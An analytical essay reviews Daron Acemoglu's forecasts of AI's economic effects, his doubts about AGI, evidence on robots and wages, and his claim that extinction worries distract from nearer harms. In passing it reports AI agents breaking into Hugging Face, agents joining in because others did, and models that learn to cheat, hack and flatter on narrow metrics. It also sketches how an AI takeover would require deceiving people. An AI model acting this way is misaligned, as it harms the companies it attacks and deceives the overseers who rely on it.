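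Some of the growth could make people worse off. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would have demanded an average of $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would have paid $19 to get everyone they knew off the platform. From this he calculates, very speculatively, that manipulative uses of AI might add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption.

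### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent a likely upper bound because he ignored the cost of reorganizing firms and the small number of businesses investing in AI. But the bound covers only the two kinds of gain he counted. The forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* examines why his forecast is so far below those of other academic economists, starting from his list of four kinds of gain.

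One of the omitted gains may be large. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that in key sectors of the American economy, capital's productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the other sources of productivity combined. They conclude that the gains from automation have come mainly from shifting tasks to machines that improve quickly.

Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and AI does it for $86, a saving of about 14 percent. If the cost of the AI then falls in line with productivity growth of 5 percent a year, the task costs about $53 after ten years, and the saving is 47 percent. Applying that saving to 4.6 percent of GDP gives a TFP gain of about 2.2 percent. This is more than three times Acemoglu's figure but still modest for a decade.

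He also left out new products and new kinds of work, which mattered greatly for electricity and the internet. They are hard to measure, and he thinks the industry is not trying to create them because it focuses on automation and on making money from personal data. His low estimate therefore partly reflects his criticism of what companies choose to build. He believes AI designed to give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information could bring much bigger gains.

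### Why he doubts that AGI is near

In *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, Acemoglu (2024) defined AGI as technology that can perform any human cognitive task. He expected AI models to need significantly more than ten years to acquire the judgment, many-sided reasoning and social skills that most jobs require, and he still thought so in June 2026. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that current models can't read a room or connect ideas from distant fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable.

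A model can improve quickly at chess because every game ends in a clear result. Calming an angry team is a hard task in Acemoglu's account because there is no clear measure of how well a manager has done it. If the model can only imitate managers, he argues, it won't become much better than they are.

This argument is stronger against superintelligence than against AGI. If a model copied doctors, lawyers, managers and engineers until it was as good as the average person in each job, it would match people across most cognitive work, which is what many researchers mean by AGI. It could also save a great deal of money, since it might cost far less than an average worker. Acemoglu's best reply is that models are still well below average on many of these tasks and will learn slowly without clear feedback.

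A second reason is that jobs combine many tasks. Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review in which Acemoglu gave the example of an X-ray technician. AI might process the images, but the technician also takes patients' histories, organizes records and coordinates with other staff. Acemoglu therefore called replacing whole workers with AI agents a losing proposition. A year earlier, according to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he said he expected no occupation to disappear within five or ten years, and that anyone who believes in AGI must have in mind a list of occupations that will.

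That is a fair challenge, but combining tasks in one job can quickly stop protecting it from automation. If a job consists of ten tasks and AI has an independent 90 percent chance of completing each one, it has only a 35 percent chance of completing them all. If its chance on each task rises to 99 percent, its chance of completing the whole job rises to 90 percent. A modest improvement on every task can therefore let a system that needed a person's help work mostly without it.

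His third reason is unreliability, which he illustrates from his own experience. He has depended on Dragon, a speech recognition program, since 1997 because of problems with his hands. According to 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of his latest essay on AI, the program was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. A recent version is said to be 99 percent accurate, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he still has to reread every email.

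In a 200-word email, 95 percent accuracy means ten wrong words and 99 percent means two, but the user still has to check all 200 because he doesn't know where the errors are. The main time saving comes only when errors are so rare that he can stop checking. This explains how a model can improve on every test while firms gain little from it. It also means that the benefit could arrive suddenly, once models become reliable enough. Dragon's history is an imperfect guide, since Acemoglu also blames corporate takeovers and poor compatibility for how little consumers gained over the next twenty years.

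He also points out that AI researchers have predicted human-level machines many times before. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident insiders, but they don't show that the next prediction is premature too. Acemoglu himself said in 2024 that breakthroughs might come sooner than expected.

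In his October 2026 exchange with Gans, Acemoglu also argued that AI agents shouldn't be called intelligent just because they act on their own. Plants and insects pursue goals largely by themselves, he wrote, but nobody would call them intelligent in the general sense. By intelligence he means something general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI agents are safe. Locusts can ruin a harvest without being intelligent, and a system that people can't stop is dangerous whether or not it meets his definition.

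### The forecast two years later

Acemoglu defended his forecast in an essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right". According to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*, the essay appeared in July 2026 in the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. It attracted attention in October, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, summarized it on X and called people's fears for their jobs overblown. Earlier that year, Suleyman had predicted in an interview, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *AI’s superintelligence gamble*, that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

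Acemoglu had published the same figures two years before the essay, so where it appeared doesn't discredit its forecast. Microsoft does have an interest in calming workers whose employers buy its software, and in his May interview Acemoglu had expressed concern about AI companies paying for economic research on jobs.

Inc. Russia reports that in the essay Acemoglu repeats the concession about the speed of progress that he made to Cowen the same month, but thinks the forecast is holding up overall. Business Today reports that he calls the 5 percent figure "no more than a guesstimate".

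In the essay, Acemoglu also gives a different reason for the weakest input to his estimate. He still expects firms to automate about a quarter of the exposed work in ten years, but he now bases this on how slowly electricity and computers spread rather than on the study of computer vision. The new argument fits language models better but is looser, because it relies on a historical comparison rather than calculated costs.

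### Better models, little sign of them in output

The evidence that AI is improving quickly is strong. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, an agent that can handle one-hour tasks would be able to handle nearly eleven-hour tasks two years later. The mathematical proofs and the hacking by AI models in 2026 are further evidence of rapid improvement. In March 2026, however, according to Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*, Acemoglu still found AI systems weak in reliability, judgment and understanding of the real world.

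Those weaknesses affect how to interpret METR's trend. An agent that fails half the time is of little use to a firm that can't easily spot the failures. When METR required success 80 percent of the time, agents could manage tasks only about a fifth as long.

The evidence for productivity gains in workplaces is much weaker. Acemoglu cites several studies that found no clear productivity gain at most firms using AI. He says that engineers spend a lot of time fixing AI-written code and that some doctors do worse when they try to combine their own expertise with AI tools. A METR trial published in July 2025 supports his point about engineers. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They used tools from early 2025, so newer ones might give a different result. The trial still shows that people's reports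 of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong.

Employment had not changed much either. Infobae cites a March 2026 Federal Reserve report that found no broad fall in job postings in industries that use AI heavily, but warned that some occupations might be suffering.

The absence of AI from the productivity statistics is weak support for Acemoglu's view, though he cites it. His own forecast implies less than 0.07 percent of extra productivity a year, which is too little to detect. Even Cowen's half a point would be hard to see, because American productivity growth often changes by more than a point from year to year. Two years of national data therefore can't show which of them is right. The data count more heavily against Suleyman's prediction, because automating most of a firm's office work would show up in its accounts.

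Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, if it is right, could explain why AI has become more capable while results at firms have been disappointing. AI has advanced fastest in programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can often check at once whether an attempt has succeeded, so a model can practice millions of times. Acemoglu explained in 2024 that easy tasks "need not be easy for humans", so a proof that people find difficult can count as easy. Most office work offers no such automatic check. This supports his description of today's systems, but it doesn't show how long the gap between easy and hard tasks will last.

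### The Economist's attack on his work

In August 2026 The Economist criticized Acemoglu's research in an article that Mint also ran as *The world’s most influential economist is oddly unconvincing*. It called him the discipline's colossus and noted that he had already published more than ten papers that year. According to a reply that Mint ran at the end of the month, the article claimed that his pessimism about AI rested on dubious assumptions and that he underestimated its economic benefits.

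The reply called the article disingenuous and objected to its use of snarky remarks by unnamed economists. Alberto Garzón gave a political explanation in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026). He wrote that Acemoglu is not a heterodox economist and that his proposals are too vague, but that Acemoglu had angered the magazine by challenging the power of large technology companies.

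Anonymous insults are poor evidence, and The Economist may well dislike Acemoglu's politics, but neither defense shows that his productivity estimate is right or makes the 23 percent figure less doubtful. To his credit, he stated every important assumption in the paper and called several of them speculative, so a critic can change a number and recalculate the result.

If AI brings much larger gains than Acemoglu expects, the most likely reason is that it can do more kinds of work than he thinks. That would be good for growth, but it would weaken his case that powerful AI is far away. Neither Acemoglu nor the critics who say he underestimates AI's benefits drew this implication.

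### What a small GDP effect can't show

Acemoglu thinks that enormous productivity gains would require something close to AGI, so his doubts about AGI give him a reason to expect modest gains. Using his estimate as evidence against AGI would be circular, because the estimate assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years, and AGI would make that assumption false.

His own model can produce an explosion if the inputs change. Suppose that workers do every task at first, that all tasks matter equally, and that AI then does a share f of them for free. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Acemoglu uses, total output is multiplied by

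1 / (1 − f)²

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Acemoglu's full model contains a condition that keeps output finite. Without it, output would be used to make machines, which would produce more output, and so on forever. People who expect AI to cause an economic explosion think something like this condition will fail. Acemoglu writes that he can't completely rule out such a "singularity", but he sees no evidence of one and does not address it in the paper. He also leaves out AI's effect on science because he considers large advances unlikely within ten years. Because his skepticism is in the model's assumptions, the evidence for it has to come from his observations about judgment, bundled tasks and reliability.

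A small economic effect also doesn't limit the harm a technology can do. Hulten's theorem weights each task by its share of GDP, which is the right weight for measuring productivity but doesn't measure destructive power. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's American output. The bombs it produced did nothing for productivity, so their effect on TFP would have given no indication of how dangerous they were.

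Hacking is another example of this problem with AI. In July 2025 Acemoglu listed IT security among the predictable kinds of work that suit current models, and a year later OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. In an article on the breach listed in Social Europe's *Daron Acemoglu*, he says the agents joined in because other agents were doing it. He thus accepts that AI can do serious damage without being AGI.

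Acemoglu's doubts about AGI are a reason to think some routes to extinction are less likely. To take control from people, AI systems would probably need to persuade and deceive them, plan for years, and run factories and power plants without human help. These tasks are hard in his sense, so if he is right that AI will learn them slowly, a takeover within ten years is unlikely. His argument is a much weaker reason to doubt that a person could use AI to design a virus, since that person could supply the judgment the system lacks. It also has little bearing on the decades after 2034.

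Acemoglu's forecast justifies even less risk than Cowen's. In the simplified version of Jones's model, a 1.5 percent rise in consumption justifies accepting an extinction risk of at most about 0.25 percent. Acemoglu's productivity estimate does not show that the actual risk is lower than that.

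## Acemoglu's claim that extinction talk hides nearer harms

In his *Washington Post* article of July 2021, Acemoglu listed four prominent people who had warned about superintelligence, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He did not discuss their reasons. He wrote about what AI was already doing to employment and about the monitoring tools that companies and governments use, including those China uses to surveil the Uyghurs. He advised readers to recognize these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

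Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that present danger is not evidence against future danger. He wrote that nobody would dismiss worries about famine in 2100 on the grounds that climate change already contributes to hurricanes. He also said the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. That goes a little too far, because Acemoglu had also denied that AI came close to true reasoning, which in 2021 was a fair reason to think superintelligence was distant.

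Alexander also questioned the evidence for present harm. Acemoglu had called AI's effect on employment its most ominous effect, and had cited a paper he co-wrote in which firms that increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent. But the same paper found no discernible link between AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries, so the harm Acemoglu described as present was still mostly a forecast.

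Alexander agreed with Acemoglu about surveillance, but pointed out that electricity also powers cameras and fences. He thought superintelligence was a different problem because it would be a new kind of actor, whose ethics people would only partly control. But he saw no need to choose between the two concerns. Researchers from both camps had already agreed on shared goals at a conference at Asilomar in California. For example, a method for working out how a parole algorithm makes decisions might later help show whether a far more capable system is hiding its aims.

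Acemoglu's argument about priorities holds only if the nearer harms are serious and preventable, and if worry about extinction uses up attention or money that would otherwise go to preventing them. He has spent most of his career studying how serious the harms are, and has offered much less evidence that worry about extinction distracts from them.

### Why companies may automate too much

Acemoglu believes that people choose the direction of technology and that AI companies are choosing badly. In the abstract of his paper *Harms of AI*, which The Living Library reproduces, he writes that AI's harms arise because companies and governments develop and use it to gain power over workers and citizens, not because they are inherent in the technology. He adds that more competition may not be enough to contain these harms.

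Taxes are one reason for this bias. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, Acemoglu calculated in an August 2026 article for *Nature* that when a worker and a machine can do a job at a similar cost, the American tax system makes the machine 20 to 25 percent cheaper for the firm. Suppose a clerk and a program can each process a firm's invoices for $50,000 a year before tax. The tax system makes the program at least $10,000 cheaper, so the firm dismisses the clerk, even though the program processes no more invoices and uses no fewer resources.

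Business habits are another. The large technology companies earn their money from corporate software and digital advertising. In his essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, which ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarizes, Acemoglu describes an equilibrium in which customers and suppliers reinforce each other's expectations. Businesses expect technology companies to offer them only automation tools, and plan for those. Technology companies look at these plans and conclude that nobody would buy anything else.

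Acemoglu also blames ideology. In the *Nature* article he described AI's leaders as a small, like-minded group who draw on philosophy and science fiction and believe that machines will eventually surpass and replace humanity. According to 虎嗅网, he also complains in his essay that these leaders generally underrate human skills. The role of ideology is the least testable part of his theory, because a company that cared only about profit would also automate a job if that were profitable. Ideology matters only where it leads companies to pass up profitable tools that would assist workers.

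He calls those tools "pro-worker AI". *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses the term for technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. MIT Sloan gives Acemoglu's example of an electrician who can take on more valuable work because an AI tool helps with unusual faults. Gans doubts that anyone knows what the term means. For instance, a tool that lets nurses make diagnoses makes nurses more valuable but doctors less so. Gans would prefer to ask whether a technology raises labor's share of national income, which statisticians can at least measure.

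### Automation without new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation reduces the demand for workers by taking over some of their tasks, but it also raises demand by making products cheaper, because customers spend what they save on other things that people make. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the saving.

Suppose a supermarket pays its cashiers $100 to serve a certain number of customers, and self-checkout machines can serve them for $95. The cashiers lose $100 in wages, and the supermarket or its customers have an extra $5 to spend. If the machines cost only $20, the extra is $80. If 60 cents of every dollar of that goes to workers elsewhere, it creates $48 in new wages, leaving aside the people who build the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $95 machines a "so-so technology", good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer.

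Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains does not reassure him about jobs. He expects AI to cut the cost of a task by only about a seventh, and savings that small would lead to little extra spending elsewhere to help the people it displaces.

New tasks are the other source of demand. Cars replaced grooms and stable hands but created work for mechanics, driving instructors and motel keepers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year, while new tasks added only 0.35 percent. The difference adds up to about 10 percent over those thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred both effects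 from changes in workers' share of each industry's income.

### Robots and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo's best-known evidence concerns industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A region full of car factories was likely to get more robots than a region of furniture makers. A simple comparison could mislead, because a local industry's struggles might lead it both to buy robots and to dismiss workers. They therefore predicted each region's robots from its initial mix of industries and from how fast the same industries in Europe had adopted robots.

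They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. According to Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, Acemoglu used these results in the *Nature* article to argue that automation can raise productivity while employment and wages fall in the places most exposed to it.

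In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, Noah Smith writes that a great many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's claim that companies that buy robots hire fewer workers. He also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry.

Results for individual companies can be misleading, though. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge studied 55,390 French manufacturers in *Competing with Robots* (2020) and found that the 598 that had bought robots hired more people, but grew at the expense of competitors, who cut jobs. If a bakery hires two people after buying an oven that halves its costs, and drives a rival with five employees out of business, a study of bakeries with new ovens will show only the two new jobs.

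Evidence from Germany is a bigger problem for Acemoglu. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar regional method in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) and found that new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing. Total employment did not fall, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. The damage from robots may therefore depend on how a country trains and protects its workers. That would fit Acemoglu's belief that the damage is avoidable, but it would weaken the case for changing the technology itself.

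To study inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. They measured how much of each group's work consisted of routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to this exposure. The study adjusts for imports and weak unions, which hurt many of the same groups, but such adjustments are never perfect. Acemoglu told Axios in *How to make AI "pro worker"* (2024) that other forces, including globalization, had also reduced the real incomes of some groups over forty years, but that automation was an important part of the decline.

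None of this is evidence about AI itself. Robots replaced factory workers in routine jobs, whereas Acemoglu expects AI to threaten office jobs that graduates hold. He told his Oxford audience in September 2026 that AI's effects on employment were barely visible so far, though programming had seen significant cuts in some tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, CBS reported steady overall unemployment but weaker hiring and falling wages in some exposed occupations, especially for workers in their twenties. A London School of Economics review of 74 studies, which Watson cites, found estimates of AI's effect on employment ranging from minus 20 to plus 25 percent.

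### From lost work to weaker democracy

Acemoglu bases his political argument on the claim that liberal democracy depends on shared prosperity. In *Daron Acemoglu on Why Liberalism Became a Victim of Its Own Success*, an interview with Mounk, he agreed that a dictator can last a long time by paying his soldiers and courtiers well. A democracy needs the support of ordinary people, who will withdraw it if the system stops working for them. He thinks this has been happening since the industrial economy gave way to one that rewards education, and that AI could make it worse.

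There is some evidence that job losses destroy democracies, but it is much weaker than the evidence that robots eliminate jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that American districts with more robots swung further towards Donald Trump in the 2016 election. But voters who change parties have not abandoned democracy, and Acemoglu also blames other causes, including social media and the cultural distance between graduates and the working class.

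The size of the threat depends on how many people lose their jobs. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if "50, 60, 70%" of people became jobless and felt that society could do without them. Yet he expects AI to take over only about 5 percent of work within ten years. AI could leave most people jobless only if it came close to AGI. His worst political fear depends on nearly the same technology as the fear of extinction, so any doubt he raises about AGI weakens the case for both.

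Even his warning on CBS that unemployment could triple within ten years goes beyond his own forecast. Tripling an unemployment rate of, say, 4.5 percent would raise it to 13.5 percent. If AI takes over 5 percent of work and nobody it displaces finds another job, the rate would rise to less than 10 percent. Acemoglu offered the tripling as a worst case, and a worst case can reasonably exceed the most likely one. People who warn about extinction reason the same way, and many of them also consider their worst case unlikely.

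His concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on AGI. He told Fortune that the debate should be about the "enormous increase" in corporate power, and about how AI displaces workers and widens inequality. In his October exchange with Gans, he found it hard to reconcile the claim that AI will transform every part of life with the claim that citizens should leave it to experts. He listed the usual reasons for trusting experts, such as political polarization, the technical difficulty of the subject and the discipline competition imposes on laboratories, and said he found many of them unconvincing.

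That argument applies to extinction as much as to jobs. If Hubinger's estimate of around 10 percent is right, a few companies are accepting that risk of extinction on behalf of eight billion people. People can object that the companies never asked them, even if they don't agree on the size of the risk.

### What Acemoglu said about extinction in 2026

Acemoglu spoke most directly about extinction in September 2026, at an event about his new book at Oxford's Mathematical Institute. A journalist asked him about the existential threat that AI developers were describing. According to elDiarioAR, he said he could not rule anything out, but he did not see a killer robot coming for everyone as the main threat.

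He also mentioned odds of one in a million for such a robot appearing within ten years, but gave no figure of his own. The printed Spanish sentence has one negative too many. He most likely meant that he does not put the chance as low as one in a million. In the literal wording, he denies only that the chance of no such robot appearing is that small, which amounts to denying that doom is nearly certain.

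Whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or, say, one in a hundred matters a great deal for policy. A person who put it at 1 percent could sincerely rank it below unemployment and still have to conclude that AI was not worth building, since 1 percent is about four times the highest risk worth accepting under Acemoglu's growth forecast in the simplified version of Jones's model.

Acemoglu said the debate about extinction hides both the present limits of AI and the mundane risks that come from who controls it. He advised his audience to be a little skeptical whenever Musk, Altman or Amodei calls his own technology extraordinary.

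He did accept the term "loss of control" from the safety debate, calling it a much better way to think about regulation than safety in the abstract. But he applied it to elected decision-makers, who he thinks are already losing control because a handful of companies are developing AI to automate work and centralize power. He does not expect AI to turn into HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

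The first kind of loss of control can lead to the second, because a company that governments cannot control can release a model that its testers consider unsafe and that people may be unable to control. The second might also happen without the first, if a government with full authority over its AI companies orders them to build something it cannot stop. In the Calcalist interview *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, Acemoglu listed "the loss of control over artificial intelligence" among underestimated dangers, alongside international wars and the death of American democracy.

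In his September article on distorted intelligence, Acemoglu contrasts societal alignment, meaning whose interests AI serves, with "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI". He writes that both matter and need different responses. Taken at face value, the quoted phrase puts rogue AI first, which fits badly with his claim about distraction. But he may only be describing how the industry ranks the two, since he goes on to doubt that well-trained models would escape control.

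In a post on the same theme, quoted by Infobae, he compared frontier models to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, rather than a super-car with a mind of its own that wants to take over from the driver. This describes the hacking incidents well, but it is not very comforting. A car without brakes can kill its passengers without wanting to, and so could the AI in the usual argument for extinction. According to Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he concludes that nobody should rely on frontier models until they are roadworthy. That is a stricter rule than many people who fear extinction have proposed.

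Some of Acemoglu's own fears could count as existential risks. In the article that MIT News summarizes, he warned that AI may undermine people's ability to learn, experiment, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do. If that loss were severe and permanent, it would drastically reduce humanity's prospects even if everyone survived. Acemoglu doesn't describe it as permanent, because he thinks societies can still change course.

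### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in a 2025 *PNAS* paper, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about harms it already causes, such as bias, and others about its benefits. All then rated their concern about different risks.

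Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. If Acemoglu's claim is that frightening stories about superintelligence make people forget about jobs and bias, this result is good evidence against it.

The experiments surveyed people who could be very concerned about everything at once, but legislatures and newspapers have to choose what to focus on because their time and front-page space are limited. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, whereas Acemoglu is complaining about a debate that has gone on for years.

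Evidence on legislation is less systematic, and it points in both directions. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. In the month before, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes and similar present harms. Britain gave a nearer harm less attention in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted to focus on national security and crime, so talk of extinction probably did not cause the change.

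In the United States, the same politicians often raise both extinction and nearer harms. Infobae reports that after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders renewed his call for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which he and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in a bill days earlier. A year before, Sanders had published a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs. Senator Chris Van Hollen responded to Coxon by calling for safeguards, a testing regime and talks with China. None of these demands would help workers who lose their jobs to AI, but there is no sign that the senators would have proposed wage policies if Coxon had not spoken out.

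Economists also drew attention to jobs that summer. In July, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized "We Must Act Now," a statement on AI and the economy that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced. It warned of large-scale job losses and did not mention extinction. According to Ekonomim, thousands of economists and AI researchers signed it. Acemoglu signed after helping to revise the text.

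Acemoglu has a better version of the claim, about what companies build. In his July essay, as 虎嗅网 translates it, he wrote that both the hype and the extreme fear are misdirecting how people develop and use AI. Enthusiasts and alarmists both picture AI as an approaching superhuman mind. Anyone who accepts that picture will measure progress by how closely machines match people and overlook tools that do something people can't.

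The industry's history gives this some support. Fear of superintelligence was among the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI employees with similar fears founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies now lead the race that Acemoglu condemns. But investors and customers have funded that race, mostly in the hope of profit. Without the fear, the same money might have gone to Google, which was already building powerful AI.

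### Which of his remedies would also make AI safer

In *Nature*, Acemoglu proposed three policies. He would tax labor and capital income the same way. He would create independent public AI agencies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, modeled on the US National Institutes of Health. They would regulate the technology and fund neglected projects, including tools for workers. He also wants clear legal rules for buying and selling data, so that people with expertise have a reason to supply it. With Autor and Johnson, he also proposes antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. The Hamilton Project lists competitive prizes among the three economists' proposals as well.

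Some economists reject any attempt to steer technology. In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution said he was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Smith argues that nobody can know in advance whether an invention will assist workers or replace them. In 1765, James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists shortly before hospitals began hiring more of them at higher pay.

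This objection is strong against a committee that decides which inventions to encourage. It is much weaker against equal taxes, because a government can stop subsidizing one side without predicting anything. It doesn't apply to limits on what a model may do while it has known faults.

People who worry about extinction might support some of Acemoglu's remedies for their own reasons:

| Remedy | What it would do about nearer harms | What it would do about catastrophic risk |
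|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labor and capital | Remove a reason to replace workers with machines that are barely cheaper | Almost nothing |
| An independent public agency | Pay for useful research that companies neglect | A lot if it could test and block dangerous models, otherwise little |
| Money for tools that assist workers | Raise the demand for skilled people | Little, unless it drew researchers away from AGI |
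| A legal market for data | Pay people for their expertise | Little, though it might make training more expensive |
| Antitrust enforcement | Reduce the power of the largest companies | Uncertain, since more rivals could mean a faster race |
| Models confined to narrow, well-defined tasks | Leave more general work to people | A lot, if companies everywhere obeyed |

Equal taxes do little to prevent catastrophe. They help protect jobs by changing a firm's decision when a machine costs about as much as a worker. But an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably do most work for a small fraction of a human wage, and companies would buy it under any normal tax system.

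Tools for workers could even increase the danger slightly. An AI assistant for electricians may run on a general model from OpenAI or Google, and every subscription helps pay for the next, more powerful model. In the September article, Acemoglu proposes keeping models within clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and training them on simpler measures that are harder to game. A model trained only for legal work would be much less likely to learn how to break into other companies' computers. This proposal would do more than any of his others to reduce the risk of extinction.

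It would also have the greatest drawbacks. Gans calls it "walls on use" and compares it to the way laboratories handle pathogens. He accepts that it could work but says that most current uses of AI would never have existed under such a rule, and that only a few approved organizations could run experiments. That last restriction should trouble Acemoglu in particular, since he wants to take power away from a small group of experts.

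Acemoglu's remedies for jobs and his remedy for unsafe models rest on different evidence, so a person can reasonably support one without the other. Smith, for example, considers AI "a very severe security threat" and wants governments to act on it, but thinks the best policy on jobs may be to do nothing.

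## Why economists expect gradual change

Cowen and Acemoglu disagree about what AI can do, but neither expects it to transform economic output within a few years, and many economists who study growth agree. This matters for the debate about extinction because, in the best-known scenario, an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to correct it. Economists have three reasons to doubt such sudden change: growth has long been steady, slow tasks hold back fast ones, and research gets harder as a field advances.

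### Steady growth and slow diffusion

Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that period, and none permanently raised the growth rate.

Electricity is the standard example of the delay between an invention and its effects. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not provide half of it until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, which were connected to each machine by belts. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which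 saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to replace a factory before it wore out.

AI can spread faster than technologies that require new buildings. But a law firm that drafts contracts with AI still has to decide who checks them, who is liable for mistakes and what its junior lawyers should do instead.

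An early reader of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) objected that businesses had needed years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied in the paper that those inventions multiplied human work, whereas sufficiently advanced AI would replace human intelligence. Cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but if airplanes need no pilots, the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights.

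Economic growth has been constant for the past 150 years but accelerated over the past 10,000, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson. One explanation is that a larger population had more ideas, which helped feed still more people. This feedback loop ended when families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can add artificial researchers by buying chips. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. One objection he acknowledged is that growth has never reached 30 percent a year.

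Someone who starts the record in 1870 will expect steady growth, while someone who starts it with the first farms may expect another acceleration. Steady growth since 1870 is good evidence about inventions that relied on people to do the thinking, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could do research.

### How one slow task limits the rest

Suppose a software firm has two equally important tasks, writing code and finding out what customers need. Let its performance of each task, a and b, start at 1, and let output be their harmonic mean, an average in which the smaller number counts most:

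output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If AI makes coding infinitely productive, 1/a falls to zero and output rises only from 1 to 2. The firm can write any program at once, but it still has to learn which programs its customers want. If one task can substitute for the other more easily, the geometric mean is a better description:

output = √(a × b)

| Gain in coding | Output, harmonic mean | Output, geometric mean |
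|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
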